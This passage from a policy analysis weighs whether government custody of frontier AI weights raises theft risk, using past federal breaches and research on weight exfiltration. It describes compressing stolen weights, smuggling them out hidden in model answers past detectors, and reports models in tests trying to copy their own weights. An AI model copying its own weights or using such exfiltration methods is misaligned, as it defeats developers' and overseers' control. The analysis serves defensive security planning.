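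Serving customers creates a different risk, because a popular model has to run on many chips, often in several data centres owned by other companies, and each site needs a copy of the weights. A government copy for a few thousand officials could stay in one place, but it would not reduce the number of copies the developer needs for its other customers. Only a transfer to the government could reduce that number, and only if the government stopped the company from selling the model or served the public from fewer sites.

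A small government site probably has an advantage over a large company because it has fewer staff, if it stays small. Google has well over 100,000 employees, but few of them need access to a model's weights, and the risk depends on how many can copy the file. Like Los Alamos, the leading developers don't publish that number. But companies can pay enough to hire very good security engineers, whom OPM often lacked.

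The government has a clear advantage in outside scrutiny. Agencies must tell Congress about a major security incident within seven days, and inspectors general or outside auditors assess their information security every year. Much of what the public knows about the failures at OPM, the NSA and the Air National Guard comes from such inquiries. AI developers face little comparable scrutiny. Lohn told the commission that few laws require these companies to defend themselves against hackers, and that those in California and New York require incident reports and "abstract cyber defenses" without much detail.

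An agency with mediocre security and a good inspector general will seem worse than a company with mediocre security and no inspector. But audits alone don't fix faults. OPM and the NSA both left faults in place for years after their inspectors general reported them.

Lohn proposed specific federal security rules for the largest AI companies. He suggested applying them to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, the threshold in California's law, because those companies can afford the expense. If Congress won't pass such a law, he thought CISA might be able to issue the rules itself, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. But CISA would currently be a weak enforcer, because it cannot make even federal agencies follow its orders and, according to Lohn, is understaffed after layoffs. He also wanted Congress to demand assurances that developers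 can protect their technology before helping them with energy, water, finance or exemptions from regulation. The companies badly want that help, so this might get results sooner than a new regulator could.

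## What the breaches share and how far they apply to weights

Nobody has reported the US government losing a frontier model's weights. Its five big breaches involved personnel files, documents and hacking tools, so they are evidence about weights only where the same failure could have exposed weights.

| Holder | What it lost | Route | Volume | Time until discovery | Who discovered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
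| OPM | Background files, personnel records, fingerprints | A contractor's stolen login, then a back door | Background files on 21.5 million people, plus the rest | 343 days | A contractor on OPM's security team |
| NSA (Snowden) | Classified documents | A systems administrator with removable media | 1.5 million documents, by official estimate | 328 days | His employer and the press, on the same day |
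| NSA (Shadow Brokers) | Hacking tools | Unknown; probably a staging server and at least one other source | Unknown | Perhaps three years | The Shadow Brokers announced it |
| CIA | Hacking tools | A developer with leftover administrator access to backups | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | 321 days | WikiLeaks announced it |
| Air National Guard | Intelligence reports | A technician's notes and printouts | Hundreds of images, plus typed posts | About 14 months | Internet users who reposted the pictures |

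### Trusted access, weak monitoring and late discovery

In three of the five cases, the thief looked after computers. Snowden was a systems administrator and Teixeira repaired workstations. Schulte wrote hacking tools, but he reached the CIA's backups through administrator rights that his managers thought they had removed. The OPM hacker was an outsider who logged in with a contractor's credentials. The Shadow Brokers' source is still unknown.

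No alarm stopped any of these thefts in time. The CIA had no activity monitoring on the affected network, and OPM kept too few logs. An agency can fix both problems by spending money. The NSA's problem was harder because it already had alerts, and Snowden's copying looked like part of his job.

Passing an inspection was little evidence of good security at the CIA or in Teixeira's unit. A failed inspection was more informative at OPM, where the inspector general had suggested shutting down unauthorised systems a month before the hackers took the personnel records.

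Outsiders discovered most of the breaches. The clearest exception is OPM's second intruder, and the Shadow Brokers case may be another. Security Affairs, a trade publication retelling Reuters' reporting, probably went too far in writing that the NSA had known about the breach for three years and kept it secret. The NSA could have known about the operator's mistake that Reuters (2016) reported without knowing that anyone had found the tools.

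### Readers and maintainers

Officials write intelligence reports for other people to read, whereas few of the people who work with a model need the file itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) names six people as examples of insiders. Three ran computers or networks: Snowden, Harold Martin, and Terry Childs, an engineer who locked San Francisco out of its own network. The other three handled intelligence as part of their work: Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst in Iraq. Montes memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home, which nobody could do with a model. A site holding weights would have far fewer people in the second group, but it would still have administrators, and administrator or technician access was behind three of the five breaches.

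Government documents have more in common with AI developers' research ideas than with weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up to its study of weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can gather its weights onto guarded servers, but its ideas are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts the researchers consulted rated human spying and careless staff as serious threats at every level of attacker.

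The Discord leak and the Snowden case therefore give more reason to worry about whether the government could protect a developer's training methods than about whether it could protect the weights. A thief can run stolen weights at once, but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen method. The two kinds of theft also overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

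### When part of the secret is enough

Disclosing a small part of a document collection can do great damage. The House Intelligence Committee, in its highlights of the Snowden review, called the damage from his disclosures "tremendous", although the press had published only a tiny fraction of what he took. By June 2016, the Defense Department's review of the whole collection had identified 13 high-risk issues.

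Half of a weights file gives a thief much less than half of the model's ability, because a model passes its calculations through a long series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume this in their analysis in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They also tried a defence based on it, in which the server keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The defence was only partly successful, because they could undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little effort, although rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

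This makes an early alarm far more valuable for weights than for documents. An agency that catches a document thief halfway has already lost half the documents, but if it cuts the connection when a model is half copied, it may have lost almost nothing of use. An alarm the day after the copying ends is too late to save any of the model. The time to discovery in each breach therefore has to be compared with the time it takes to copy a model.

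### How long the copying takes

A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. A thief can shrink the file before sending it. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but a thief can compress them much further and repair the damage to the model later with some extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a small public model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had trained it on. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The same compression would reduce the trillion-parameter model to about 144 gigabytes.

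| Copying speed | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (144 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 megabytes a second, to a fast portable drive | 67 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 4 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 17 days |

The full file would take 231 days to transfer at 100 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection. Even a transfer that slow could have finished before OPM, the NSA or the CIA discovered their losses, if the thief had a connection to send it over. The compressed model would also fit within the CIA's lowest estimate of how much data Schulte took.

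The right-hand column may be too pessimistic about defenders' chances. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to 1.5 bits each, its exam score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits it lost five points. They retrained that model on much less text, which may explain some of the difference. They suspect that larger models compress better, because they compressed a 70-billion-parameter model even further with little error in its numbers, but they did not test how well the compressed model worked. Compressing the weights also uses computing power on the victim's machines, which a defender might notice.

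Developers can make the thief's job harder by limiting what leaves the server. Brown and colleagues imagine hackers who control a model's server but have to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to customers, some of whom are fake accounts they run. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If defenders have a chance p of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

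The paper's upper figures for a text-only service are 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages a day, with a tenth of every answer available for hiding data. At that rate, stealing a model of 1.8 trillion parameters would take 6,000 days, or about 188 if the model were compressed 32 times. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, as the paper assumes, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. But the 0.1% is a guess, and at 1% a day the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. The government's record gives little reason to assume the higher detection rate for an agency that has not tested its monitoring.

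Checking the model's answers for hidden messages narrows the channel further. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes doing this on a separate server, and estimates that it would make a theft take 200 times as long, turning two days into more than a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a test that defenders can apply after every answer without accumulating false alarms. Across four models, the test quickly caught the cruder attacks, but within the 250 answers observed it missed some that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

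At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000 fake accounts would need almost 80 years to collect even the 144-gigabyte version. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

A site that serves only its own staff could set a much tighter limit on outgoing data. Sending 3,000 officials ten pages of text each would take about 90 megabytes a day. At that rate, sending out the full file would take 61 years, and the compressed one more than four, even if every byte sent were stolen data. No document system could work under a comparable limit, because its purpose is to deliver the documents.

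None of these limits would stop an insider like Snowden, who could copy the full file onto a pocket drive in about an hour. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude such insiders. The new techniques therefore help much more on a system connected to the internet than on an isolated classified one, where an insider with a drive is the main danger.

### A secret that has to be running

A model's weights have to be loaded on working chips while it is in use, so they can't stay locked in a vault the way an old document or a finished tool can.

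A server that runs a model does a single job, so its traffic is easier to predict than an office network's, which helps the defender. Brown and colleagues think simple inspection of the outgoing data could catch a good deal of theft. They add that the computing each request needs varies widely, which gives an intruder some cover. Snowden had far more cover than this because of his job.

A running model can take actions, which creates a danger that none of the five agencies faced. Pistillo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which models attempted to copy their own weights elsewhere. They caution that behaviour in such tests may not carry over to ordinary use. In July, however, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. Most of the government's rules on insider threats define an insider as a person, so an agency could follow them all without monitoring its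 models. If an agency let a model help administer the servers that held the model's own weights, the model would have much the same access as Snowden had.

Leaked weights could also be traced by a method the NSA did not have for its tools. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a small model, recording when and where that copy was made. They could still read the label perfectly after further training, though they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. If every authorised copy carried its own label, investigators could use the label in a recovered model to identify the site that lost it. But they would first have to obtain the stolen weights, and they would have no opportunity to do so if a foreign intelligence agency used the weights privately.

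### What five known failures leave out

The famous breaches don't include thefts that the thieves kept secret. Schneier observed in his essay on the Shadow Brokers that stolen hacking tools are much more valuable if the thief keeps them secret, which made him doubt that Russia would have published them. Stolen weights are also more valuable when kept secret, because a state that said nothing would keep its lead over everyone else, and the model's owner would have no reason to prepare for what the model might do.

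Thieves who keep quiet can go undetected for much longer than the times in the first table suggest. Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, and Montes spied for Cuba for about 16. So the table probably understates how long the government would take to notice a theft by someone working for a foreign state, which is the kind of theft that matters most for weights.

The table also has the opposite bias, because secrets that stay safe don't make the news. To turn five breaches into a rate, we would need to know how many comparable systems the government runs and for how long it has run them. Five failures would be a disaster among ten systems but might be an excellent record among ten thousand. Nobody has published such a count, and it would be hard to decide which systems to include. OPM's network and a nuclear weapons laboratory are both government systems, but an average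 breach rate across the two would not tell us how secure either one is.

Six prominent cases of people taking classified material came to light between 2010 and 2023 (Manning, Snowden, Martin, Pho, Schulte and Teixeira). More than a million Americans hold Top Secret clearances, so a very rough estimate is less than one known case a year for every two million cleared people. This is far lower than the one in a thousand that Nevo used to illustrate the risk of a leak. The real rate must be higher, since there were other cases and some thefts remain undiscovered. More importantly, most of those million people could never have copied anything as valuable as a frontier model. A foreign service would concentrate on the few dozen who could, and their rate of betrayal might be very different from the average.

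### Secrets that held

Evidence of successful secrecy is harder to find, and some of it is less reassuring than it first appears. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept the design from Germany but lost it to the Soviet Union through Klaus Fuchs and other spies. According to AI Frontiers, the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. At Los Alamos, managers separated the working groups and monitored contact with the outside world. The public learned of the bomb only when the United States used it.

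Venona, an American project to decipher Soviet intelligence messages, is a similar case. The government kept it from the public for about half a century, but Moscow learned of it within a few years, partly from William Weisband, a linguist who worked among the American codebreakers. In both cases, someone counting leaks to newspapers would have concluded that the government had kept its secret, even though the country with the most to gain already had it.

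Historians need the other side's files to establish that a secret was kept. Nobody outside Beijing or Moscow can check what China and Russia have taken from American classified systems since 2013. The CIA's belief that WikiLeaks never got the Gold folder is one of the few recent pieces of evidence that a secret was kept, and it concerns only WikiLeaks. No theft has been reported of the model on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, but it has been there for only about a year and a half, which is too short a time to show much.

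The leading AI developers' clean record has the same weaknesses and proves little. Suppose five developers have each guarded frontier weights for four years, or 20 developer-years in total, without a known theft from their own servers. If the chance of a theft were 5% a year at each company, there would still be a 36% chance of no thefts in that time. At 14% a year, the chance would be about 5%. These figures assume that the companies would notice every theft and that the news would get out. If only half of all thefts became known, even an annual risk of 28% would leave about a 5% chance of no known thefts.

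The calculation also counts every year equally, although the motive to steal weights has grown. The government has run a larger number of sensitive systems than the developers have, and for much longer than they have existed, so it would probably have had more famous breaches even if its security had always been better than theirs.

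## Whether government custody raises or lowers the risk of theft

Neither the government's record nor the developers' gives a reliable yearly rate of theft. But some conclusions about custody hold whatever the rates are, because they depend only on how the risks of separate copies combine.

### Two copies, two chances

Let d be the chance that somebody steals a model's weights from the developer in a given year, and g the chance that somebody steals them from the government. Suppose d is 10% and g is 5%. These figures are invented, and they make theft from the government half as likely as theft from the developer.

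With an added copy, the weights stay secret only if both holders keep them safe. If the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the chance of a theft is

1 − (1 − d)(1 − g) = 14.5%

The second copy raises the risk by almost half, even though it is in safer hands than the first.

The risks are probably not independent. The two sites would run the same model on similar chips, with much of the same software and perhaps the same visiting engineers, so one flaw or one dishonest engineer could expose both. This overlap lowers the total risk, because some thefts from the government would happen in years when the developer lost the weights anyway. But the total can't fall below the developer's 10% annual risk, the larger of the two, because a second copy does nothing to prevent theft from the developer. The total lies between 10%, if the government loses its copy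 only in years when the developer does too, and 15%, if the two thefts never happen in the same year.

A government copy might draw some spies away from the developer, which would reduce d. However, they would switch mainly because they thought the government's copy was easier to steal.

### How much help would make up for the extra copy

The government might also help the developer improve its security as part of the same arrangement. If this help lowers the developer's risk to d′, the total with an added copy is 1 − (1 − d′)(1 − g). That is lower than the original d only if

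d′ < (d − g) / (1 − g)

If d is 10% and g is 5%, the government's help would have to cut the developer's risk by almost half, to about 5.3%, to offset the risk from the extra copy. If g is at least as large as d, no amount of help can lower the total risk, because the government's copy alone is at least as risky as the developer's was before the help.

A transfer replaces d with g, plus the risk of losing the weights in transit. A 1% chance of loss in transit would bring the total to about 6%, well below the original 10%. But this only works if the developer destroys its own copies, and a company that serves customers cannot do that because it needs the weights on its servers to answer requests. If it keeps serving the model, the government's copy is added to the developer's copies instead of replacing them.

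Even if the company stopped serving the model, the government could not be sure that every copy was gone. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once people know a dangerous model exists, a country may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. A government could more easily check a company under its own laws, because it could search the company's buildings and question its staff, but it would still have to rule out a forgotten backup. The transfer lowers the risk only if the combined chance of theft in transit or from a leftover copy is below the same 5.3% threshold.

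These results depend heavily on where the government keeps the weights. The table holds d at 10% and leaves out the risk in transit.

| Where the government keeps its copy | g | Total risk with an added copy | Total risk after a complete transfer | With an added copy, the developer's risk must fall below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A civilian agency's ordinary servers | 20% | 28% | 20% | No level is low enough |
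| A classified network with average controls | 5% | 14.5% | 5% | 5.3% |
| A compartmented intelligence facility with few staff | 1% | 10.9% | 1% | 9.1% |

A copy on a civilian agency's ordinary servers nearly triples the risk in this example. A copy in the compartmented facility adds less than one percentage point, and fairly modest help to the developer would offset that increase. But these figures are guesses too, and a site's official status doesn't reliably show which row applies to it. The CIA's DevLAN, for example, was classified and isolated, but its users shared administrator passwords.

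How much a government copy adds to the risk of theft also depends on the developer's own security. If a developer had reduced its risk to 2%, adding a government copy with a 5% risk would raise the total to 6.9%, more than triple the original risk. Several government copies would raise it further. If the model-sharing exchanges in Trump's June memorandum put the weights at three sites with a 5% risk each, and the developer's risk was still 10%, the total would be about 23%.

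### What only the government can offer

How far d′ falls depends on what the government can do for a company that the company cannot do for itself.

The government can investigate people more thoroughly than private employers can. Commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that clearance investigators also examine a person's debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and that lying to them can have legal consequences. As evidence that ordinary checks are too weak, it cites North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities.

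Clearing a whole AI company would be very difficult. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that requiring clearances for everyone is not viable because the companies depend on so many people who aren't American citizens. Clearing only the few dozen people who can copy the weights would be easier. Gekker and colleagues also suggest using parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Clearances don't prevent all leaks, since Snowden and Teixeira both held one.

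The government can also watch the foreign intelligence officers who try to recruit employees. A company may monitor its own staff, but it has no lawful way to follow those officers. Government counterintelligence officers can sometimes learn of a recruitment attempt before the employee has stolen anything, which is when a warning is most useful for protecting weights.

Spy agencies that have broken into foreign hackers' systems may know whom those hackers plan to attack and how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers, unlike governments, lack access to this kind of classified threat intelligence. Agencies could share more of it, but the companies would need some staff with security clearances to receive it.

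Government hackers could also test a company's defences. According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial testing service can fully imitate the best-resourced state attackers. IFP wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to attack important AI systems every quarter, using flaws unknown to the software's makers. Some tests would start from an employee's login, to find out what a rogue employee could reach. Such a test on DevLAN would probably have exposed the weaknesses Schulte used.

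Only a government can threaten another government with sanctions. Gekker and colleagues point out that the United States has not said what it would do to a country that stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure, so a foreign intelligence service may expect to go unpunished. They say American officials can usually identify the hackers in major attacks but find it harder to publicly prove who was responsible. Threats also do little to deter a thief who expects the theft to go undetected.

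The government can provide all of this help without holding the weights. Investigators can vet a company's engineers, and government hackers can test its servers. Suppose this help cuts the developer's risk of theft from 10% to 5%. Adding a government copy that also has a 5% risk would raise the total to 9.75%, almost the original level. An arrangement that bundles help with custody can therefore look harmless or even beneficial, because the help offsets the risk that custody adds. Officials may want a copy for other reasons, such as keeping a military system running if its supplier objects, but they would be accepting a higher risk of theft.

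### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for government control on security grounds in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He quoted an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China would probably still be able to steal them if this were its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take "more or less, a government project".

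The estimate is one person's guess, and it concerns a top-priority operation, so it is not a yearly risk. If it were right, and the developer's risk were 60% and the government project's 9%, moving the weights into the project would cut the risk of theft to 9%. Adding a copy there while leaving the developer's in place would raise it to about 64%. So the argument supports transferring the weights without leaving a copy with the developer, or bringing the companies up to the project's standard, but not sending an agency an extra copy.

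The 9% figure also applies to a facility that somebody would still have to build. Aschenbrenner wanted isolated data centres, with physical security like that of the most secure military bases, for both training and running models. Researchers would work in secure rooms, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA would keep attacking the system to find its weaknesses. The NSA had still not properly implemented its own two-person controls eight years after the Snowden leaks. A new site could start with better rules and a much smaller staff, but its builders would have to avoid failures that existing agencies did not avoid.

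Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the government does not have "a perfect track record" on security. He cited the theft of clearance files from OPM as an example of what foreign spies can do, but the theft also counts against the government as a guardian of the weights. He argued that only the government has the infrastructure and expertise to protect secrets on this scale, along with the authority to vet people intensively and imprison them for leaks. This is a good reason to want the government's help but a weaker reason to give it custody, since it can provide most of that help without moving the weights.

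Aschenbrenner also argued that private companies can keep secrets. Some trading firms have strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep them secret. He thought AI companies could probably cope with ordinary economic espionage, but would need the government once China made stealing their secrets a top priority.

A single project would have another advantage if several companies held equally good models. If three companies each had a 10% risk of theft, the chance that at least one would lose its weights is about 27%. Merging them into one project with a 5% risk would cut that chance to 5%, provided the old copies were deleted. Taking over only one company would cut it to 23%, because a thief could still target the other two. Without a merger, each company would have to cut its own risk to about 1.7% to match the single project.

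This calculation assumes that spies would try no harder against the merged project than against one of the companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work), gives reasons to doubt this. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more resources, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought could not tell whether the overall chance of theft would rise or fall. It thought a merger was more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which would have the skill to get in and the strongest motive to try.

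*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that closing every route for spies could take years, slow a country's AI development and drive away the foreign researchers its companies rely on. This objection applies both to a government project and to a company under equally strict security rules.

Government ownership of AI companies is separate from government custody of their weights. The R Street Institute describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies, and reports that Trump administration officials have talked with AI companies about the government taking shares in them. Either arrangement could leave the weights on the same servers with the same people guarding them, in which case the risk of theft would not change.

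### Leaving the weights with companies

A larger group of writers wants the government to pay for or require better security at AI companies while the companies keep running their models. They include Feldman and colleagues, who in November called the labs' security a national responsibility, and Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of IAPS, who say in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the companies cannot protect their most valuable models alone.

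Companies have too little commercial reason to pay for the strongest defences, and Gekker and colleagues write that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, a figure he called rough. If the figure is close, a company that spent that much when its competitors did not would fall behind them, which is a reason for a subsidy or for rules that bind all AI companies.

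RAND, in a study of how the government could promote better security at AI companies, warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. To avoid this, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) proposes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the government leave low-risk models unregulated and keep the strictest rules for the most dangerous. Developers of those models would use data centres that the government audits, the government would vet and clear their staff, and the law would treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. The companies could keep their weights under this plan, and Arnold thinks a full "Manhattan Project-like program" may not be necessary.

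The weakness of this approach is that it leaves the weights with companies, whose industry has had its own security failures. Google took 19 months to notice Ding's uploads, and Trenchant put the thief in charge of its investigation. Security requirements would help only if they covered the right safeguards and somebody checked that companies met them. DevLAN had passed its official security checks, which did not require activity monitoring. Gekker and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every working reactor. An inspector on site is much more likely to notice a shared password or an unlocked rack than one who reads the company's paperwork once a year.

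Gekker and some of the other contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, so they have a financial interest in their paper's recommendation of more testing. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The case for inspections does not depend on their paper, since the audits of OPM and the NSA found serious problems that the agencies had not fixed.

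Time is a bigger difficulty. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take more than five years of sustained work by government and industry, which is a very long time in AI. Whatever the government decides about custody, the companies will spend some years guarding models that a determined state could probably steal. An extra copy made during those years would also be vulnerable, unless the government already had a site much more secure than any it has described in public.

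To shorten the wait, Nevo's proposal for IFP, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a two- to three-year effort to develop the tools for SL5. The tools would then be ready if the country needs them, but companies would not be forced to use them all at once. When Nevo wrote it, no facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a leading state. The government would first study whether such a facility is feasible, then build small pilot sites for running models, and finally build full-sized data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

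This plan falls between the two camps. The government would own the data centres and run them in partnership with companies, an arrangement similar to the one at Los Alamos, which contractors run for the government. Weights stored there could be in government custody even if the developer's engineers did most of the work. IFP also suggests using the pilot sites in emergencies to house models that turn out, after training, to be too important to leave where they are.

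An unreleased model would suit such a shelter best. Covino and Delaney argue that these models are the most important to protect, because they are ahead of anything the public can use. An unreleased model also has no customers, so the developer could move it to the secure site and delete all other copies, which it can't do with a model it is selling. Its researchers could then use the model over a tightly restricted connection. The developer would also have to delete the partly trained versions, and it would lose some of the speed that makes it want the model. But this is the only kind of transfer that might meet the conditions in the arithmetic without shutting down a business.

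### The case against handing anything over

Few writers argue explicitly that the government's security record makes it unfit to guard model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) comes close when it warns that a central project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement. It takes no position on whether centralising would be wise, and considers how to make a project safer if one goes ahead.

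The argument rests mostly on the five breaches. Agencies took about a year to notice several of the thefts, and a stolen model cannot be recalled. Auditors had already reported weaknesses at some of the agencies. Ladish also cites the F-35 fighter. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and Chinese spies broke into some of the less secure ones, used that access to get into others, and stole many of the aircraft's designs, which the government had strong reasons to protect. Fewer companies would probably have access to a model in government hands than worked on the fighter, but each would give spies another way in.

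This is hard to rebut as an argument against an added copy. Even if the government's record is good, a second copy adds some risk whenever g is above zero, unless every theft from the government would coincide with one from the developer. The record affects how large the increase is. If the copy were kept at a compartmented site with g at 1%, officials could reasonably decide that a small increase in risk was worth accepting to have a model they control. If it were kept on an ordinary civilian server, it is hard to think of a use that would justify the danger.

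The argument is weaker against a complete transfer, where the question is whether g is lower than d. A list of government failures alone cannot settle that, and it is weak evidence about a new site with a small staff if most of the failures happened on large networks. Brundage cites the OPM breach as proof that security is hard, but he does not conclude that nobody can protect weights. He points out that governments have guarded nuclear weapons for decades while keeping them ready for use. However, a missing warhead is easier to notice than a copied file, so the comparison overstates how well anyone could guard weights.

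Brundage's other example is closer to model weights. Private companies hold the master cryptographic keys that let browsers check whether a website is genuine. A thief could copy such a key without removing the original and use it to do billions of dollars of damage, but the companies routinely keep their keys safe. So private custody can work for at least some extremely valuable data. The companies succeed partly because they use special hardware that can use a key without revealing it, and engineers hope to do something similar for weights.

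### Sealing the weights in hardware

Gekker and colleagues call the proposed device a secure weight module. It would store a model's weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, letting only requests in and answers out. An administrator could run the model or replace the whole device but could not copy the weights. This would prevent an administrator from stealing the weights the way Snowden and Schulte stole files, whether the administrator worked for the government or a company.

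The module would let an agency have its own working model without a copy that its staff could carry away. If modules at both sites cut d and g to 1% each, the total risk would be about 2%, compared with the original 10% from the developer alone. The developer and the government would still have to agree on who controls the module's keys. The developer might be able to use them to disable the government's model, which Trump's memorandum is meant to prevent, and the government might be able to use them to load the weights onto less secure machines.

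Nobody has built a full module yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that making one that could resist physical attack by a leading state might take 18 months to four years. A finished product is probably several years away. The module would also have to be fast enough to run a large model, and it would not stop distillation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a larger version of the same idea, a data centre for running models at SL5 with one-way data links between its parts. The data centre is also only a design so far, and either a company or an agency could build it.
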